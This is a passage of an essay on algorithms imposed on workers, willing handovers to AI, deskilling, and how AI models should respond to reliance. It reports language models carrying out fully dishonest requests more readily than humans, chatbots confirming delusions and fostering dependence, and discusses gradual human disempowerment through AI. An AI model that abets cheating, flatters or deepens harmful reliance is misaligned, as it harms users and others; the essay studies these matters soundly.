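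Workers also followed the algorithm more where sales were steadier, which fits Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that people turn down algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. But Kawaguchi did not experimentally vary how steady sales were, so the machines with steadier sales may have differed in other ways.

Workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, complied far more. An algorithm set which items packers in the company's warehouses should put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that the packers departed from these instructions for only 5.8% of packages. Some departures happened because workers had information the algorithm lacked, and others because the instructions were hard to carry out exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

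Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm instead of disciplining the packers. Their version predicted when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, it reduced the rate of switching for these packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%.

Packers may follow the algorithm's instruction without having any opinion about the algorithm, since they have to use some box and the prescribed one is often no more trouble than another. We therefore can't conclude that the packers accepted their algorithm and the vending machine workers rejected theirs. The packages with high rates of switching are more informative, because the instruction seems to have hindered the packers in those cases.

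### A forced trial

An employer can also impose an algorithm briefly so workers can learn how good it is. Cao, Hu and colleagues, in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, studied this at a Chinese online education company. Its salespeople booked trial lessons for potential customers and could let an algorithm pick the teacher. They used it for only about a fifth of bookings, and often for the customers who seemed least likely to buy.

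For three weeks in 2019, the company made 59 workers use the algorithm for every booking, barred 53 from using it, and let 59 choose. Over the following month, when everyone could choose, the forced trial raised use of the algorithm by 15.8 percentage points.

The algorithm did not sell better than the workers did. According to the appendices by Cao and colleagues, forcing workers to use it made no reliable difference to the share of bookings that led to a purchase. Its advantage was saving work, as CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* explains, so the workers had been turning down an easier method that was about as good as their own.

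Cao and colleagues think the trial corrected the workers' beliefs about the algorithm. A worker who gives an algorithm only her worst leads will see it fail, and a forced trial lets her see how it does with good ones. Workers whose sales rate rose most during the trial used the algorithm most afterwards, which supports this explanation.

But some of the workers who had to use the algorithm may have wrongly credited it for a good month. The average sales rate rose by 1.64 percentage points in their group and by 1.56 among workers who were free to choose, so nearly all of the first group's improvement would have happened anyway.

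Requiring workers to use the algorithm did not noticeably increase departures. After the experiment, 48 of the 59 workers who had to use it were still at the company, compared with 47 of the 59 who could choose. But with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The appendices do not list workers' sense of autonomy among the measures. In the CUHK article, Cao warns that resistance may grow if employees feel pressured without a clear context.

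### Does choosing matter in itself?

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of choice, but the workers who had to use the algorithm also used it much more. Their later behaviour could reflect their experience with it, the loss of choice, or both.

A clean test would keep the algorithm, the task and the amount of use the same. Researchers could ask everyone which of two algorithms they preferred, give half of them their choice, and assign the other half an algorithm at random. Some people in the second half would receive the algorithm they had wanted anyway, and would differ from people who chose the same algorithm only in having had it assigned to them. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, so nobody can say how much of the difference between chosen and imposed algorithms comes from the choice itself.

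*Give Me a Choice* (2024) tested an AI system that restricted people's options to different degrees. People who had a choice felt more autonomous and found the task more meaningful, and both effects grew over time. Taking the choice away made their decisions more accurate, because the AI was very accurate. An employer who looked only at accuracy after the first day would miss much of the loss in autonomy and meaning.

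### When the algorithm replaces a manager

Many imposed algorithms take decisions away from a manager rather than from the worker. If a courier's boss used to assign her routes and an algorithm now does, she has as much control over them as before. Whether she is better off depends on whether the algorithm does the job better than her boss did and whether she is treated better under it.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested algorithmic case assignment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where 95 legal analysts worked on 1,405 cases against companies. Some analysts received their cases from managers, and others from an algorithm that balanced workloads and took account of approaching legal deadlines. Analysts in the manager group finished about 40% of cases on time, and the algorithm lowered that share by about 5 percentage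 points. It had no measurable effect on fines or appeals, so the analysts did not seem to be working more slowly in exchange for better quality.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to information that the managers had and the algorithm lacked. The managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, and they had some idea of who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. The agency had run the algorithm before hiring 34 of the analysts, so the algorithm could not have used any data about them.

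The same system worked better when it only suggested completion dates, which analysts were free to ignore. These suggestions, made for a random selection of cases, raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly in cases assigned by managers. The experiment covered one algorithm during an unusual half-year when the agency took on dozens of temporary staff, so it does not show that managers generally assign work better than algorithms.

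At Alibaba, replacing the manager with an algorithm seems to have helped. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which 50 warehouse workers used lists of about 20 items to collect ordered goods. Half got each list from a manager, and half got it from an algorithm by scanning a bar code. Ferreira and Cermeño León report that workers in this research, by Bai and colleagues, considered the algorithm's assignments fairer and became more productive. The algorithm may have done better here because assigning a list of items to fetch requires much less knowledge of the worker than assigning a complex legal case.

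Other evidence suggests that workers do not always mind being managed by an algorithm. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) studied 504 workers on an online marketplace and found no significant difference between AI and human management in the workers' performance, motivation, commitment or sense of fairness. Several gig workers interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from regulating automated management* preferred their app to earlier low-paid jobs, where managers had constantly changed their schedules and emotionally abused them. But they were comparing the app with bad managers, and might well prefer a good manager to the app.

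A lack of complaints about an imposed algorithm is weak evidence that it treats people well. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), workers reacted less emotionally to an evaluation by AI than to one by a human, and tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. The paper warns of "silent exploitation", because anger at an unfair boss normally helps restrain employers.

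### Being watched by an algorithm

Employers use algorithms to monitor work as well as to assign it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on how people respond to being monitored. In two of them, students worked on ideas for a theme park over a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" appeared to monitor them. After three minutes, the monitor told the students in each group that they were not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone.

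In the first of these experiments, 31% of the students under the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those under the assistant. They also came up with fewer ideas, 6.1 on average against 8.4. But the assistant spoke to the students while the AI sent text, and the AI stayed in the room throughout. When Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the next experiment, the gaps shrank but did not disappear. Twelve percent criticised the AI and nobody criticised the assistant, and students under the AI came up with 6.2 ideas, compared with 7.7 for those under the assistant.

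Schlund and Zitek count the lower output as a form of resistance. Students under the AI felt less autonomous, which statistically accounted for their complaints but not for their having fewer ideas. They may instead have cared less about impressing a machine. An employer would lose the same output either way, but would need different remedies for defiance and indifference.

In another experiment, 814 people imagined selling products by telephone while a human or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. Some read that the purpose was to evaluate them, others that it was to give them feedback for their own development. They rated their autonomy and their intention to quit from 1 to 7:

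| Purpose and measure | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Feedback: autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Evaluation: intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Feedback: intention to quit | 4.34 | 4.55 |

People monitored for evaluation felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a human. When the monitoring was for feedback, the difference in autonomy could have been due to chance, as could the difference in intention to quit for either purpose. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to feedback raised autonomy by 0.69 points, about twice the 0.36-point difference between the algorithm and the human in evaluation. The purpose of the monitoring therefore affected autonomy more than who did it, which supports putting the goal first among the five points, although these participants were only imagining the job.

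None of the participants in these experiments chose their monitor, so the results compare two kinds of imposed monitoring. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue that people may prefer an algorithm to a person when tracking informs them instead of controlling them, because no human is judging them. That describes the owner of a fitness watch fairly well, but if her insurer required her to wear the same watch, its errors could cost her money.

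In a field experiment reported in *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, AI improved the feedback that employees received, which made them more productive, but telling them that the feedback came from AI made them less productive. A company could therefore gain by hiding the source, but its employees would then not know that an algorithm was judging them.

### Reasons for and against imposing an algorithm

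Protecting other people is probably the best reason to impose an algorithm, since a doctor's wish to decide for herself does not justify a worse diagnosis for her patient.

Consistency is another reason. If 50 managers assign shifts by their own judgement, two couriers with identical records may get very different hours, and neither can easily find out why. One algorithm can treat identical records identically, but it also repeats its mistakes. A manager who wrongly believes that part-time couriers are unreliable harms the part-timers on her own team, while an algorithm with the same fault harms every part-timer in the company. It is easier, though, for an inspector to test one algorithm for that fault than to test 50 managers.

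Employers can also point to gains that workers would otherwise miss. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, researchers from the forced trial argue that compulsion can help employees understand an AI tool's benefits and learn to use it well. Their experiment supports a temporary requirement followed by a free choice more than a permanent requirement, because workers who are not allowed to stop using the algorithm cannot act on what they have learned about it.

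The employer also has to be right that the algorithm is better. Peru's agency picked the assignment that its own projections ranked most productive, and its analysts still finished fewer cases on time. Such errors are harder to discover when the employer allows no exceptions, because nobody can show that another way works better.

A firm can let staff make some exceptions to an algorithm and block others. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied staff who overruled a pricing algorithm at one of Europe's largest online retailers, in two field experiments with around 700,000 products. Some overrides harmed the company's results and others improved them. The researchers could predict which were likely to help, so a company could allow those and block the rest. This is a more precise version of the right to correct, but the company still decides what counts as a good correction.

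The most serious objection to imposed algorithms is that they can work as intended and still harm the people under them. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reports that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures made some platform workers feel pushed to accept unsafe work. Workers also said they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Having many couriers waiting helps a platform serve customers quickly, so a more accurate algorithm would not necessarily help the couriers. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protection, and we cannot tell from these accounts how common the problems are. But Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a survey by the EU agency Eurofound in which more than 40% of platform workers reported problems such as intrusive surveillance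 and limited autonomy.

### What European law gives people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to algorithms outside the workplace. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

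The right has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. In the first and third cases, she can still give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The right also covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it doesn't apply if a human plays a real part. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

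Article 22 would rarely help the courier with her routes, since one bad route is unlikely to count as a significant effect. It could help her if the firm's software closed her account.

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with her situation more directly. It covers businesses that organise paid work by individuals through an app or website, at a customer's request, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, as Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* sets out. Its main rules on algorithms are:

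- Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them.
- Workers can have a human review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*.
- An algorithm may not fire anyone.
- Platforms may not monitor private conversations, track workers who are off duty, predict whether they will join a union, or process data about their emotional state.
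- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce such a system or change it substantially.

The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her. The platform must then prove otherwise, and its use of automated monitoring is one of the relevant facts, as The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. An algorithm that gives the platform more control over a courier may therefore also help her claim sick pay and a minimum wage.

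EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a count by EUobserver. A few other countries had already adopted parts of the directive. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them, but a directive generally gives a worker rights against a private company only once those rights are in national law. A courier in Italy should therefore be able to use the new rights now, while one in Germany, which had not published a draft law by late November, has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law.

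Even where both laws apply, they change only some of the five points. The courier learns more about the algorithm and has a way to get its errors corrected. Her representatives have a say before the platform introduces it. But the platform still sets the goal and chooses the planner, and she gets no general right to work without it.

### Targets for using AI

Some employers set a target and let workers decide how to meet it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests (code changes that colleagues have accepted). The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them and how much.

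Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed on the date of the announcement. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow with use. In He and colleagues' main estimate, AI had multiplied each developer's output by 1.46 by the end, and the rest of the increase came with company-wide changes. The target probably got many people to start using AI, but they chose when, so the study cannot measure exactly how much the AI contributed.

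The target also affected people who had no interest in AI, since a developer who never used the tools would still have had to review code the tools wrote. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and by April 2026 about 90% of pull requests were labeled AI-authored. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but reversals would not reveal every defect.

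Other companies give employees less choice. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made it "a fundamental expectation" that every employee use AI effectively, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. An engineer who starts using AI after such dismissals may just want to keep her job. EU platform law would hardly help her, because a company that tells its own engineers to use AI is not a platform under the directive.

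### Defaults, competition and missing alternatives

People can also end up with an algorithm that serves someone else without anyone ordering them to use it. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), participants chose from lists of lotteries. One algorithm ordered the lists to suit the participant and another to suit the platform. Under both, participants tended to pick lotteries near the top, and the platform's order led them to choose lotteries with lower expected values, even though they always made the final choice. Similarly, a driver may have chosen her route planner and be free to leave it, but she no longer fully sets its goal if it lists first the route past a sponsor's petrol stations.

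Competition can effectively take away people's choice to refuse an algorithm, even when nobody requires them to use it. Suppose that self-employed couriers earn €5 a delivery. One of them makes 10 deliveries a day on her own routes and could make 12 with a route-planning algorithm. She would earn €10 more a day with it, but she values choosing her routes at €12, so she refuses. Then the other couriers adopt the algorithm, and the rate falls to €4.20 a delivery. She now earns €42 a day on her own routes and would need the algorithm, with which she would earn €50.40, to match the €50 she earned before.

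She still values her routes at more than the €8.40 difference. But if she needs €45 a day to live on, she has to switch. She ends up with almost the same income as at the start, but without her own routes. Her customers have gained from the lower price, so the change is not simply a loss. But anyone who counted the planner's users would assume she had switched willingly.

Sometimes the human alternative disappears. Most of Bambauer and Risch's respondents preferred a human decision-maker when everything else was equal, but if every bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, a customer can refuse it only by going without a loan. She can still ask for a human to intervene under Article 22, but the reviewer will usually know what the algorithm decided, and Agudo and colleagues found that incorrect support from an apparent AI system affected people's judgements.

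## When does a willing handover harm the person, and what should an AI do about it?

A willing handover harms a person when she loses something she would have kept if she had foreseen the loss, such as a skill she still needs or a decision she wanted to make herself. An AI should normally do what she asks, because many handovers involve no such loss. If there are signs that she would object to the loss, the AI should mention it or offer a different kind of help. Researchers have only begun to measure how often this harm occurs.

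### A gain each time and a loss overall

Suppose a doctor finds early growths in 28% of her patients when she works alone and in 31% when an AI helps her. She starts to use the AI whenever she can. After some months she is out of practice and finds growths in only 24% of patients on days without it. On any single day she does better with the AI than without it, so using it is always the right choice for that day. But if the AI is available for only half of her examinations, her average is now 27.5%, slightly lower than the 28% she managed before she had it.

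In general, the AI improves her average only if the share of cases in which she can use it is greater than:

loss ÷ (loss + gain)

In this example, the doctor's unaided results fall by 4 points, while working with the AI raises her results 3 points above their original level. She therefore has to use the AI in more than 4 ÷ (4 + 3), or 57%, of her examinations to do better overall than she did before. She is unlikely to notice the problem because she compares the AI with her current ability, not her original ability.

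Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found a similar pattern in real patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on it was switched on for some days and off for others. The study covered 19 experienced doctors:

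| Period | AI | Examinations | Doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

In the second period, the doctors found growths in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI. At their earlier rate, they would have found them in 184. When they used AI, they also found growths in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, although that difference could be due to chance.

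The AI may not have caused the decline, because other things also changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients also differed, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centre with the best initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as we would expect if its first three months had been unusually good by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

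If the AI was responsible, the doctors probably became less attentive rather than less able. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and using an AI on some days for a few months gave them little time to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After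 adjustment for patient differences, neither group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it. A decline may therefore last only as long as people keep using an AI. But the Norwegian results don't rule out a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Relying on an AI could plausibly make people less skilled, but nobody has yet shown by how much or for how long.

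Losing a skill is not always a harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. She is no worse off unless she has to find her way without GPS or needs the old skill to notice when GPS is wrong. But the colonoscopy doctor still works without the AI on some days, so her loss of skill harms her patients.

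### Dishonesty at one remove

People may also do things through a machine that they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. In one task, the machine reported die rolls, and higher numbers earned the participant more money. Some participants had to write a rule for each number, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to spell out the lie. Others chose the examples the machine would learn from, or set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

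Participants sought more cheating from the machine when they didn't have to tell it exactly what to do. About 95% were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about one in seven were honest when they set the machine a goal. The effect appeared whether they chose to delegate or were required to.

When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest requests. Warning the models against cheating reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

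Whether the cheating harmed the participants is less clear, since they earned more by it. The risk to the user is clearer outside the laboratory. A taxpayer who tells an AI agent to get her the largest possible refund may become legally responsible for a false claim she would never have typed into the form herself. An agent could reduce that risk by describing any doubtful claim in plain words and asking her to confirm it, because she could then cheat only by knowingly confirming a false claim. If she wanted to cheat all along, the handover harms other taxpayers more than her, and respect for her choices does not justify helping her.

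### Conversations in which users may lose their judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm to users' judgement in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest but is short of time may ask an AI to write to the planning office for her. If the letter argues for something she does not believe, sending it does not express her values, although she could have written a better letter herself.

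A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three types:

| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
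| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI for all her moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Users typically asked for the answers they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted them with little resistance. In its own account of the study, Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency.

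The frequencies are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, where one level separates "moderate" from "severe". Small error rates also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 conversations that received that rating.

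Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

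To learn what users thought, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but it remained above average when there were signs of false beliefs.

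The fall in ratings is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret following the AI are bound to rate the conversation badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy against her, and thinks the AI helped her see it, has no reason to complain, so good ratings cannot show that a handover was harmless.

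### Many small handovers

A handover can leave the person who makes it better off and still do harm when many people do the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions in this way, without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Their argument has four main steps:

1. AI becomes able to do more of the work in the economy, culture and government, and people hand it over because the AI is cheaper or better.
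2. Companies, media and states then depend less on people.
3. These institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they come to serve them less well.
4. The losses reinforce each other. For example, people who have lost economic power find it harder to get the government to restore it.

An invented example shows how sensible choices can lead to such a loss. Suppose each of a city's 100,000 residents can let an AI agent handle her dealings with the council. Each handover saves that resident time worth €10 but makes the council slightly less attentive, which costs every resident 0.02 cents. She gains far more than she loses from her own handover, so she makes it. But if all 100,000 residents do the same, each gains €10 and loses €20. A resident who refuses alone is even worse off, because she still loses about €20 and saves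 no time.

Some evidence supports the first step. People often refuse better algorithms when they choose for themselves, but competition can push them to switch, as it did with the couriers. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win but their work does not reflect their human members' values, people could lose influence while still appearing to be in charge.

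The third step is more doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments do not usually neglect them, because they vote, own property and have rights that courts enforce. People can therefore have influence without being needed. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that human judges, officials and police officers uphold those rights, and that most of them expect to grow old. If AI did these jobs too, a government might find it easier to ignore people it did not need. No society has been in that position, so the reply is hard to test.

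People can also hand over a task without handing over influence. If an agent tells the council exactly what the resident would have said, the council still hears from her, perhaps more often than when she had to write the letters herself. She loses influence when the agent says something else or when nobody at the council has to take notice. The argument therefore depends on how well agents represent their users, as well as on how much users delegate.

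The last step assumes that people cannot stop the process once it has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is questionable because people who lose their income or status can protest, boycott companies and vote for limits. The EU's new rules for platform work show that institutions can respond to complaints about algorithms. Such responses work only if people notice the loss while they can still reverse it, which is why Kulveit and colleagues call for more data on human influence as well as regulation and international coordination.

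The argument shows that consent to each handover does not make the overall result acceptable, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the worst result is likely. The study of Claude conversations does not settle whether it is, because advice on relationships reveals little about who controls a government. The study is also not independent support, since two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

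A chatbot cannot solve this kind of problem by refusing individual requests. The resident who has to write her own letters loses her €10, and the council is no more attentive than before. Laws can help more, for instance by requiring a human official to be accountable for certain decisions.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have written rules about harm to individual users. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and is written mainly for Claude. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. If she relies on Claude for emotional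 support, Claude should give that support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter users or try to make them more reliant, and it warns against paternalism.

In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user regards the AI as a companion. It also forbids the models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. The rule on ties concerns loneliness more than lost skill, so it offers little guidance on how to respond to the person who asks for code.

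Written rules do not guarantee that an AI will follow them, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from a month before Anthropic published this text, so we cannot use them to judge whether its rules work.

### Finished code for two users

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI for a program that combines twelve monthly sales files into one. She needs the totals for her accountant and does not expect to write programs herself. The AI should give her finished code, tell her how to run it, and mention anything that could make the totals wrong, such as sales that appear in two files. A programming lesson would waste her time, and she loses no skill by handing over the task because she never knew how to program.

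A trainee programmer then asks for the same program. She has mentioned that she wants to learn and will soon have to do similar tasks in a job where she cannot use AI. Writing the program herself would take three hours, while finished code would take ten minutes, so finished code would save her 170 minutes now. Suppose the practice would make each later task 20 minutes faster. Finished code would then save her time overall only if she has eight or fewer such tasks ahead of her, because over nine tasks the practice would save her 180 minutes.

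The AI can help her by suggesting how to divide up the problem, letting her try the first part, and showing her where her attempt goes wrong. She may still say she just wants the code, perhaps because the program is due in an hour or because she learns best by studying a working example. The AI should then give it to her, after at most one reminder of what she said earlier, because she is allowed to change her mind and knows her situation better than the AI does.

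Most requests come without any such background. For those, a sensible default is to give the finished code and offer to explain it, since a user who doesn't want the explanation loses only a second or two. Asking every user about her goals before helping would take more of the shop owner's time than it was worth.

Many people already make this distinction themselves. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues studied set their agents aside to learn, and they did not need an AI to protect them from their own requests. A beginner may be less able to make the distinction because she does not yet know which skills she will miss.

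### Would she endorse it on reflection?

The endorsement test is better than asking whether a user is satisfied. The trainee may be delighted with the finished code today and still agree, when she thinks about her new job, that she should have written it herself. The test also allows deep reliance. A person who hands over all her bookkeeping and never wants to deal with it again can endorse that without hesitation. Sharma and colleagues likewise point out that deferring to somebody is not in itself disempowering.

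Regret is an unreliable guide to what someone would endorse because it depends partly on how things turn out. A user may regret sending a carefully considered message that the AI helped her write because the recipient reacted badly, even though sending it was reasonable. Another user may send something out of character and never regret it because it happened to work. The test would be fairer if it were based on what the user would choose knowing the likely costs and benefits but not the outcome.

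A harder problem is that reliance can change the judgement the test depends on. A user who has come to believe that the AI understands her better than her friends do may still endorse her dependence on it after an hour's reflection. Asking what she would have said before she began doesn't fully solve this, because people also change for good reasons. A person who has discovered that she hates bookkeeping should not be bound by her earlier wish to learn it. It may help to ask whether the user can still explain what she has given up and whether she could stop without great difficulty. Neither question settles every case, but both are easier to answer than the question of what she would think after ideal reflection.

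The AI must also guess whether the trainee wants to learn, often from a single conversation. If it wrongly assumes she does, it annoys her and wastes her time, but if it wrongly assumes she doesn't, she may lose practice she needed. The best response depends on which mistake is easier to undo. She can correct the first by saying what she wants, so a brief question or offer is usually safe. But if another user asks the AI to confirm that her family is spying on her, it should not do so, however much she wants it to, because agreeing could do damage that a later correction won't repair.

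### Respecting a choice when the provider profits from it

There is a strong case for letting users decide. They know their own lives, bear most of the consequences, and often have reasons they see no need to explain. Bambauer and Risch's argument that people are usually the best judges of their own interests applies here too. An AI that insists on teaching people who asked for answers replaces their goal with its own, much as an imposed algorithm does. It would also be odd for an AI to give an adult less help than she would get from a human programmer she had hired.

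This case is weaker when the user doesn't know what she is giving up. The doctors in Poland could not have weighed a decline that nobody had measured. It is also weaker when she can no longer easily stop, like the users in the Claude study who said they could not get through the day without the chatbot. In both situations, she can respond to information or an offer of other support, so an AI can usually help without overriding her.

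A separate reason for caution is that a company that sells subscriptions has an interest in keeping its customers, and a trainee who learns to write her own programs may cancel. A human tutor has a similar interest in keeping pupils, but she does not talk to millions of people at once, and her pupils can more easily compare her with other tutors. The company also has a reason to look after its customers, because they may leave a product that makes them feel worse or gets a reputation for doing so.

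Forbidding the AI to seek revenue does not remove the conflict, because the company still decides how to train the AI. Developers commonly use people's ratings in training, and users in the Claude study gave higher ratings to conversations that could harm their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, a program that guides training by predicting which answers people will prefer, would make this worse. They had it choose between answers to 360 prompts that invited harmful replies, and its choices did not change the share of harmful replies much. Training of this kind may therefore not push an AI towards harming users' judgement, but it does not reliably steer it away from doing so.

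Providers also control most of the evidence. Anthropic concedes that AI companies often publish analyses of the questions that interest them rather than those that interest outside researchers. It has let three external institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, but they had to use Anthropic's analysis tool. An experiment could show more directly whether the conflict is real. Researchers could randomly give some learners finished code and others hints, then test everyone a month later without AI and count how many in each group had kept their subscriptions. If the learners given hints had learned more but cancelled more often, the provider would keep more subscribers by giving finished code, even though it taught them less.
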